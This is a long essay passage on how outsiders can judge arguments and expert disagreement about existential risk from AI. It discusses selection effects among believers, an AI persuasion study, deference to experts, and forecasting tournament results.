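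A few of the points Gray puts in the second group do affect how much an outsider should believe. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because people reason about it from first principles without experiments. Gray accepts that the difficulty of testing predictions is "a huge problem". Experiments on AI behaviour have become much easier since then, but nobody can yet run one on a superintelligence. Cegłowski also claims that enthusiasts gain credibility by having outlandish ideas. If so, they would produce striking arguments for disaster whether or not disaster was coming, and hearing one would be weaker evidence of danger. Gray disputes the claim and says researchers pay more attention to careful thinkers.

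### The warnings that this policy would block

Gray's broader objection is that you can criticize someone's appearance or psychology just as easily when they are right. He says a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false, which means it has a high likelihood ratio. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody could credibly say the same. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost.

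The main problem with epistemic learned helplessness, the policy of never letting anyone argue you into strange theories, is that some strange theories are true. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in Vienna that they were carrying a deadly disease from the autopsy room to women in childbirth, and that they should disinfect their hands. His theory seemed strange at the time. A colleague who followed the policy would have gone on infecting his patients. If every doctor had followed it, nobody would have discovered that the consensus was wrong.

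Alexander accepts much of this. He thinks people who never learn helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can find out that something everyone takes for granted is false. So his policy works for most people partly because a few others don't follow it.

Giving no weight to how convincing an argument sounds also does less harm if people remember that they can still use measurements. Deaths in Semmelweis's clinic fell sharply after the handwashing began, and a colleague could have counted them without trusting his own judgement of medical theories. Gray lists five propositions and says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them. One is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". An outsider can likewise watch for that without being able to assess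 the rest of MIRI's reasoning.

You can also ignore an argument and still act on your prior. A colleague who gave Semmelweis a 5% chance of being right should have washed his hands anyway, because washing takes little effort and patients' lives were at stake. The objection is strongest when nobody can test a warning in advance and the precautions are expensive. Believers say superintelligence is such a case. Gray thinks it is acceptable to miss every unprecedented success when experiments are easy to run, but not when one failure could be fatal. He is right about how much harm a mistake could do, but that doesn't help a gullible reader recognise which warnings are true.

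### What if a machine is making the argument?

Cegłowski's cat example was meant to show that intelligence may not be enough to get others to do what you want. AI has since done better than he suggested, at least at persuasion. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it.

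Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid for about eight hours of preparation. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI by about 21 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

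The models seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

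The study suggests that the likelihood ratio for being persuaded in this way is low, though it doesn't measure that ratio, because these findings are correlations and policy proposals aren't simply true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots talked people into and out of conspiracy theories. Greater persuasive power can make persuasion weaker evidence. Suppose a human advocate would convince you 60% of the time when right and 30% when wrong, a ratio of 2. If an AI model would convince you 90% of the time when right and 80% when wrong, its ratio would be only about 1.1. From a prior of 1%, being convinced by the human would raise your probability to about 2%, while being convinced by the AI would raise it to only about 1.1%.

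A persuasive argument used to take some skill and effort to produce, so its existence was weak evidence that someone capable had taken the conclusion seriously. Now anyone can get one from a chatbot in seconds, for AI risk or against it. An outsider who asks for one should ask the same model to argue the other side just as hard, then check a few claims from each. Outsiders should also be careful with long lists of short points, whether they come from a chatbot, a believer or a sceptic.

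## Why do people who have studied the argument longest tend to believe it?

People who have spent years studying the case for AI risk mostly seem to believe it, and an outsider who doesn't trust their own reaction to the argument can take that into account. Asked in Field's survey whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the handful of safety researchers gave an average answer of 1.57 out of 5, where 5 meant strong agreement, and the academics gave 3.27. This difference may be good evidence for the argument, because learning more about a subject usually brings people closer to the truth, but it would also appear if unconvinced people stopped studying.

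The economist Philip Trammell explained how this happens in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. In Trammell's model, people hear an unusual claim, such as "Sikhism is true" or "AI safety is the best use of charitable money", and listen to a first round of arguments. Those who aren't impressed leave. The others raise objections, a believer replies with a second round, and so on. How strong each round seems to a listener depends on its real strength plus a random error, so equally careful people can disagree about it.

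### Five steps and a thousand people

Suppose the argument has five steps, and each person has an 80% chance of accepting each step, whatever they thought of the other steps. A thousand people start studying the argument, and anyone who rejects a step stops.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave | Share of its hearers who end up believing the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
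| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

The share of believers is higher among people who get further through the argument, although studying it has not made anyone more likely to accept the next step. If all 1,000 people had to hear the whole case, 67% would reject at least one step, but among those who hear the fifth step, 80% are believers.

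The believers will also find each sceptic easy to dismiss. They can truthfully tell any of the 672 sceptics, whichever step that person left at, that four in five people who considered the same objection disagreed with it.

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. If people accept the steps of a false argument as readily as those of a true one, the 80% is not evidence for the conclusion. Suppose instead that people accept each step 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Then learning that someone who reached the fifth step accepted it has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. If you picked someone at random, took them through the argument and found that they accepted all five steps, the ratio would be 0.59 divided by 0.33, or about 1.8. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how many people left at earlier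 steps, which outsiders rarely know.

The effect is stronger if some people are generally easier to convince. If half the audience accepts each step 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the average for the first step is still 80%. But by the fifth step, about four in five of those remaining come from the easily convinced half, and 90% of those remaining accept the step. If the argument is sound, though, the easily convinced half may just be better at recognising sound arguments.

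Real people don't encounter arguments in a fixed order. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the repost, preferred a model in which people encounter all the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the subject. He didn't think the change made much difference.

### How a weak step protects the others

The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, added that a weak early step drives away people who would have criticised the later ones. Suppose only 20% of people accept the first step, and 80% accept each of the rest. Of the 1,000 people who start, 800 leave at the first step and only 118 at the later steps, compared with 472 before. The later steps are no better, but a quarter as many people reject them, and 80% of those who hear the fifth step still believe the argument.

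1a3orn compared this to emails from fraudsters who claim to be in Nigeria. That claim puts off nearly everyone, so the fraudster doesn't spend time on people who would have seen through the scam later. A rude leader can have a similar effect, because fewer people bother to read him and his followers then notice that nobody has refuted him. 1a3orn thought this could happen whether or not anyone intended it.

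People may stop at an early step in the argument because it is hard to believe, even if it is true. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng used to compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An expert who thinks the technology is that far away has no reason to study how a superintelligence would acquire its goals, even though they might be well placed to judge that question. Progress in AI has since made the early step much easier to accept, so more people with relevant expertise should now be reaching the later steps.

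### What if the critics are bad?

Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, replied that the critics' arguments had helped convince him. He held back at first because the case was complicated and he could imagine a clever person talking him into it even if it was false. Over about four years he read critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that "they didn't seem to even understand or address the main points".

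Trammell's model predicts much of this. If the main points come in the fourth and fifth steps, only 184 of the 672 sceptics heard them. The rest will seem to have missed the point, whether or not the argument is sound. Someone who rejects the second step also has no need to answer the fourth.

Arnold's reply is stronger if the critics misunderstood the step they were rejecting, and also if he has read critics who went through the whole case. He says he has now seen some who dealt with most of the real points, and that none persuaded him the risk was small, though a few changed how he thought about what to do. Their failure to persuade him is better evidence than the failure of hasty dismissals. But Arnold is also one of the people who kept studying the argument, so he judges those critics as someone who already finds the earlier steps convincing.

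Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism should raise one's credence, but thought the selection effect was so strong that arguments could provide only very limited evidence. That seems right for outsiders who only hear that the criticism is bad. Outsiders who read the criticism themselves can learn more if they look for the best objection to each step of the argument instead of the average one.

### Who is missing on the other side?

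The same process can make sceptics overconfident. In a university department where nearly everyone stopped at the first step, a student who worries about AI will seem eccentric. Her colleagues may never hear the reply to their objection. They will know several clever people who dismissed the idea, without knowing how briefly those people considered it.

Career choice also affects which views a survey captures. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone has a reason not to make a career of building it, so a survey of AI researchers will miss some of the most worried people. Researchers may also have a financial interest in the risk being small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists career selection as a possible reason for AI researchers' low estimates, and adds that a better appreciation of the technical difficulties could raise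 those estimates.

Safety researchers also chose their subject. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. So the people who have studied the argument longest are partly a different group from those who have studied machine learning longest, and each group can say that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

Sceptical *arguments* are scarce for another reason. If you think there is a serious chance that everyone will die, you have good reason to write about it, answer objections and raise money for others to do the same. If you think the chance is one in a million, you will probably work on something else. Few people are paid to spend years improving the case that AI won't destroy humanity. The sceptics who do write may be unusually angry or just enjoy arguing, and their work can look careless beside that of full-time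 researchers. An outsider who compares the two sides' writing will therefore tend to overrate the believers' case, while one who counts opinions among AI researchers may underrate it.

Believers can reply that if the danger were real, there would also be more arguments for it than against it. They can add that people have argued about this for two decades, so a decisive objection is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But that depends on how much scrutiny the arguments received in that time.

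### How much scrutiny had the argument received?

Garfinkel (2018) asked *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. Their interest in AI risk was growing quickly, and some were changing careers because of it. Yet the published case that AI accidents could derail civilisation consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces. There was "very little substantive written criticism". Many experts had expressed doubts, but hardly any had gone through the case point by point.

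Garfinkel thought that many AI researchers, perhaps most, "bounce off" the argument when they read a summary of it. People outside the field might keep their doubts to themselves for fear of sounding ignorant, and they were unlikely to become experts just to object. Events could not quickly correct the community's mistakes either, since its predictions were about the distant future. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to his talk, said more bluntly that "We have no good critics."

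He also objected to the argument itself. Most of the writing came before the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. It usually described a system that became extremely capable and then received a goal. In machine learning, roughly speaking, developers specify the goal or feedback first, and the system becomes capable by training on it. The stories also relied on one system suddenly leaping ahead of all others.

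Garfinkel recommended watching for what he called *justification drift*, when a community stays committed to a cause while its reasons keep changing. Drift can be a sign that people are looking for reasons to believe what they already believe, but reasons also change when people learn something. He admitted to some drift himself, from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying more about political instability, and allowed that this shift may have been sensible. He still thought AI safety was among the most promising things to work on, partly because fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on it with the very long term in mind.

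More criticism soon followed in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview in which Garfinkel went through Bostrom's case and the assumption of sudden leaps. In a later online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that new criticisms had helped to change views within the community. One example he gave was a 2018 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which argued against a very fast takeoff. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," he wrote, though he wasn't sure what.

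An important objection had apparently been available for more than ten years before someone who took AI risk seriously wrote a widely read version of it. That is what you would expect if most sceptics had stopped studying the argument early. It also shows that people who keep studying it can still find faults and change their minds.

Since then, Grace has published her list of gaps in the argument, and Thorstad has examined instrumental convergence in detail. Researchers can also now run experiments on systems that act on their own, which hardly existed in 2018. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) still wrote, in a philosophical paper on popular arguments against existential risk from AI, that this scepticism had received only limited rigorous treatment despite the media coverage. The argument now has serious critics, but the two sides have not had equal scrutiny.

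### Someone who stayed without being convinced

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree and several years' experience in machine learning. She helped run an effective altruism group, where many of her friends worried about AI. In 2019 she borrowed *Superintelligence*, soon gave up on it, and told the group she would worry about people misusing AI instead. Later she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion, and then that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway.

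In Trammell's model she would have disappeared at this point, but her friends were still listening to her. One said he took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important. He was treating her doubts as expert evidence, though she had not yet read the book.

So in 2021 she set out to read until she either agreed or knew why she didn't. After finishing *Superintelligence*, she took the risk less seriously than before, partly because of a passage about borrowing values from AI systems built by aliens in other universes. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much more credible. She then took a course on AI safety, but by 2022 she still had no settled view.

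When she asked convinced friends what they had read first, they usually said they had started reading because they had always found the subject important. She found three people on the course who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in AI safety, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. The same book had put her off, and people who reacted as she did were less likely to be on the course. She knew that her sample was tiny.

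Hyvärinen learned to explain why a machine clever enough to know what people mean would not necessarily do it, which she had once been unsure about. But she also caught herself putting on an "AI safety compatible" manner in discussions and feeling relieved afterwards that nobody had noticed. She liked her friends and feared that rejecting their main concern would mean leaving the movement. When she asked them, they said they would still want her around.

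Hers is only one person's account, but it shows why so few well-informed people remain undecided. Becoming well informed takes a lot of time, and a person who studies the argument that long has usually made friends on one side. Even a determined newcomer may underestimate the work. Nielsen (2023) reports in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought but needed several months.

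People also leave after accepting the whole case, which Trammell's simple model omits. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer says that no argument for the risk stayed convincing once its familiar terms were replaced with more accurate ones. The writer also suspected that wanting a sense of cosmic significance had contributed to the belief. If many such people leave quietly, a count of those who remain will also exclude them.

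### How to separate filtering from learning

Surveying an audience before and after a talk is not enough to explain why people who have studied the argument longest tend to believe it, because the audience may have been unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares ran such surveys at Harvard in March 2026, when Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average probability given to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The audience's average was therefore about 34 points above the researchers' before the talk, a gap more than five times as large as the rise between the two surveys. Some of that gap may come from the more than two years between the researcher survey and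 the talk, and from the Harvard question's added assumption that AI development would go largely unimpeded. Some may also come from self-selection, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than the others, the real effect of the talk was smaller than measured. Before the talk, people who already knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates. This is slight evidence against the view that study leads to belief, but it can't settle the question because the audience was self-selected.

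Researchers could investigate this by questioning a thousand new machine-learning students about AI risk, then questioning all of them again five years later, including those who had left the field. Suppose 75% of the students who went on to study AI risk closely were worried by the end. If 70% of them had been worried at the start, most of the pattern would come from who chose to study the subject. If only 30% had been, something must have changed their minds, though it could have been their friends or new jobs rather than the arguments.

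To rule that out, researchers would have to choose people at random and pay them to hear the entire case, with the best objection to each step, whether or not they found the beginning convincing. If each of five steps persuaded 80% of people, 33% of this group would end up believing the conclusion, compared with 80% of the volunteers who reached the fifth step. The researchers would also have to keep track of anyone who quit, or the results could again leave out people who found the early steps unconvincing. Field's randomly assigned texts were far too short for this, but some studies have paid sceptics to engage for much longer.

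Even this experiment would measure how persuasive the case is, not whether it is true. To help separate the two, half the participants could learn the material from a believer and half from a sceptic, and everyone could then take a test on facts that both sides accept. If the people who scored highest reached similar conclusions whoever had taught them, they had probably learned something. If each group moved towards its teacher's view, the teaching was mostly persuasion.

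There is also an easier way to include the critics who leave early. Researchers could find people who reject the second step, ask them to suppose it is true, and have them judge the other three. If about 80% of them accepted each one, like the people who stayed, then leaving these critics out would make little difference to how strong the other steps look. If only 40% did, much of the later steps' apparent strength would come from leaving them out.

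## Whose judgement can an outsider rely on?

An outsider who can't settle the arguments alone might still find someone whose judgement they can trust. *Deference* means adopting another person's credence because of who holds it rather than because of their reasons. People often defer to doctors and mechanics. But well-qualified people give probabilities for AI risk that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so an outsider who wants to defer has to choose between them.

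In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose which experts to trust without becoming one. He examined five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these.

### Arguments and credentials

You can sometimes accept an expert's conclusion by checking the premises and the reasoning yourself. Goldman thought novices could seldom do this, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. But you can also watch two experts argue and work out which one knows more. If Anna can respond to all of Ben's evidence but he can't respond to hers, she probably knows the subject better, even if you can't tell whether her responses are right. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign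 of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

Believers often do well by this standard, because they have published replies to most of the common objections. But since few sceptics work on this full-time, an unanswered argument for AI risk may only show that none of them had time to answer it. A fairer test is whether each writer can describe the other side's view in a way the other side accepts. An outsider can check that by asking the other side, without knowing who is right.

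Goldman regards credentials as a record of agreement with other experts. Universities give degrees to students who have mastered what the examiners consider a field's basic methods and facts. Nobody can examine students on what a superintelligence would do, because nobody knows the answers. An outsider can't choose between Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun by comparing prizes, because the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Hinton is worried too, but LeCun has long dismissed such fears.

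The award shows that all three understand how neural networks learn, which matters for the premise about misalignment. It is much weaker evidence that they know whether an AI system could hold power over a society, because that also depends on security, economics and politics.

### Does it matter how many experts agree?

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2%, but Kestin and Soares report that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. Half the researchers said 5% or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to pull the average to three times the median, so sceptics and believers can each cite a figure that favours their view.

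*An International Agreement*, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, says there is "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites a survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, while 62% did not. It also cites the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign that. Many experts agree that the risk deserves attention but disagree about its size.

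The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, now collects precise forecasts every month from a panel of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One of the project's co-authors, Arvind Narayanan, considers probabilities of AI extinction too unreliable to guide policy. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of early results, reports that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute had to revise its first account of the results after readers objected to how it had presented a question about what the panel would later conclude.

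Even a large majority may be weak evidence if its members copied one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert believing it. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X|H)}{P(X|\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y|X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y|X \text{ and not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert is three times as likely to believe hypothesis H if it is true as if it is false. Her belief should then triple an outsider's odds on H. If a second expert always copies her, his agreement adds no evidence. If he examines her reasons and agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by another 1.5, for a total factor of 4.5. If he is as reliable as she is and reaches the same view independently, the total factor is 9.

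An extreme case is Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for which he asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. He doesn't treat their answers as independent judgements, because the models have probably learned the results of published expert polls from their training data, and developers' choices in aligning them may also have affected the answers. Adding the models' answers to the survey would therefore mostly count the experts' answers twice.

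Human experts copy less slavishly, but many believers have read the same few books, and many sceptics have heard the same few dismissals. Goldman thought a small, independent group could be better evidence than a larger one that follows its leaders. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. Followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, which is one reason to be careful with the principle. A student who joined Hinton's side after comparing him with LeCun adds some evidence, even if she now repeats everything Hinton says.

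### Who gains from saying so?

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If two reports conflicted, a novice who knew only their funding sources would have good reason to prefer the one funded by a non-profit.

This is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether financial interests lead people to overstate or understate the risk. *An International Agreement* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk of a civilisation-wide disaster at between 10% and 25%. Some critics say he is advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful, and that alarm may bring regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. On this view, the true risk is lower than he says. But the head of a company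 also has an obvious reason to reassure investors, customers and governments, so one could equally argue that his financial interest leads him to understate the risk.

If Amodei would have given this figure whatever the truth was, an outsider should ignore it, not move towards the opposite conclusion.

Goldman says a novice may favour an unbiased expert over a biased one, but most people in this dispute have something at stake. AI companies need investors, and safety charities need donors who take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares have sold a book about doom, and Narayanan and Kapoor have sold one called *AI Snake Oil*. Goldman also worries that a whole research community may be biased, for example if its members habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. That could happen among both AI risk researchers and AI developers.

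Some statements are harder to explain by financial motives. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015. He and others didn't announce OpenAI until ten months later, so he had no AI model to advertise. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. This makes it more likely that both men meant what they said, but they could still be wrong. A sceptic who turned down a well-paid safety job because he thought the work was pointless would deserve the same credit for sincerity.

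### A tournament of forecasters

The best evidence on track records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in various global dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, explained their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

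A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians for what AI might do by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The extinction question counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people left, but not permanent disempowerment.

The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar numbers, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, but they remained far apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months. (The institute later tried again with 22 people, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*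 describes.)

Neither group was neutral. The report behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* found that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The answer format may also have affected the estimates. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested that.

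The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for forecasts beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. The participants who did this best were less worried about AI extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters gave it a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. People who predict others' answers well may also judge the future well, but the superforecasters did better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

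### What the first results showed

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

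| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results give a modest reason to prefer the experts' view on how fast AI will advance. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected, so the true factor is probably closer to that of a single result, which is between 2 and 4.

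The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two climate questions. Participants forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on green hydrogen, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram when it actually cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect technology to move quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

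Moti Mizrahi cites evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty do no better than novices. The tournament contradicts the strongest version of that claim, because educated members of the public scored well below the typical participant, by as much as the 3rd percentile falls below the median. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so an outsider who defers should probably use a group's median instead of choosing one forecaster.

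### Does short-term accuracy tell us anything about a century?

The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so skill at short-term forecasting may still help with long-term questions, but these results give an outsider no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

A good record on these questions is also limited evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen will have an excellent record until something does, and with existential risk that first miss would be the catastrophe itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments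 suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. Believers can't claim an advantage here either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where forecasts can soon be checked.

Short-term results can still affect the individual steps. However, a follow-up survey in 2022 suggests that superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would do, not how soon it would arrive, so the progress made by 2025 probably wouldn't bring their estimates close together. Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so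 the assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

Forecasters may also have learned from their mistakes about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

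Forecasts of harm would be more useful than forecasts of test scores for deciding whose judgement to rely on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel, superforecasters and the public forecast losses from cybercrime and smaller disasters involving AI, as well as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. People who forecast the smaller harms accurately will have earned some trust on how AI does damage, but they could still be wrong about whether the damage would grow until humanity couldn't recover.

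### You may need to be an expert to find one

Track records help only if outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, notes that anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, but a novice can't tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense. Outsiders can sometimes test a field indirectly, through another field that depends on it. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders can't test its experts either directly or through another field. You need expertise in such a field to recognise who else has it. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

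Outsiders can judge machine learning researchers partly by their results, because anyone can see that chatbots work. Some safety researchers contributed to that success. Paul Christiano, for example, helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, which companies used to make chatbots follow instructions. That is a good reason to listen to him about how today's systems respond to training. But chatbots would work just as well whether or not a superintelligence would try to seize power, so their success isn't evidence for anyone's theory about that. By contrast, a working nuclear reactor is evidence that its designers understand the relevant physics, because it would probably fail if they had the physics badly wrong.

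Outsiders can therefore test experts on AI progress and on whether training produces the intended behaviour, but hardly at all on whether AI systems could take and keep control of a society. Nguyen calls a field where outsiders can barely test the experts a *cognitive swamp*. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the specialists were doing. The last two premises of the argument for AI risk are at least that hard to check.

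In such places, Nguyen says, people can fall into a *runaway echo chamber* without being lazy or dishonest. They use flawed judgement to choose an expert, learn from that expert, and then use even worse judgement to choose the next one. Someone who finds talk of an AI's goals silly will probably think the sceptics are the most sensible experts, and find such talk even sillier after a year of reading them. Someone impressed by *Superintelligence* may go the other way. Nguyen still thinks expert advice can be useful, since a person with moderately good judgement can choose a good adviser. But outsiders should choose at least some of their experts for a reason unrelated to their conclusions, such as how well they predicted AI progress.

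### Should outsiders set their own view aside?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, would tell an outsider to rely very little on their own reading of the arguments. In *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), he says you should usually adopt the view of the relevant experts, even when the arguments seem to you to support a different one. If two equally good thermometers disagree, you have no reason to favour the one you own. Lewis still wants people to work out what they would believe on their own judgement alone and to tell others. This fits Goldman's point about copying, because a consensus of people who had all deferred to each other would be very weak evidence.

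Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks experts deserve trust when they have strong incentives to be right. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Officials at the Bank of Japan had no such incentive, he says, and he sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money. He believes the results proved them right after the bank changed course. He also treated his wife's winter depression with far more light bulbs than any standard treatment used, and it seemed to work.

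These examples show that amateurs can sometimes do better than official experts, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose them. A fair record would also include the times he disagreed with experts and was wrong. He does advise readers to make bets and admit their mistakes, which would provide such a record. His argument about incentives is stronger, but it applies to his own side too. AI companies reward staff for making systems more capable, and safety organisations depend on people who think the danger is serious. Neither has much reason to pay someone to show that its main assumption is false.

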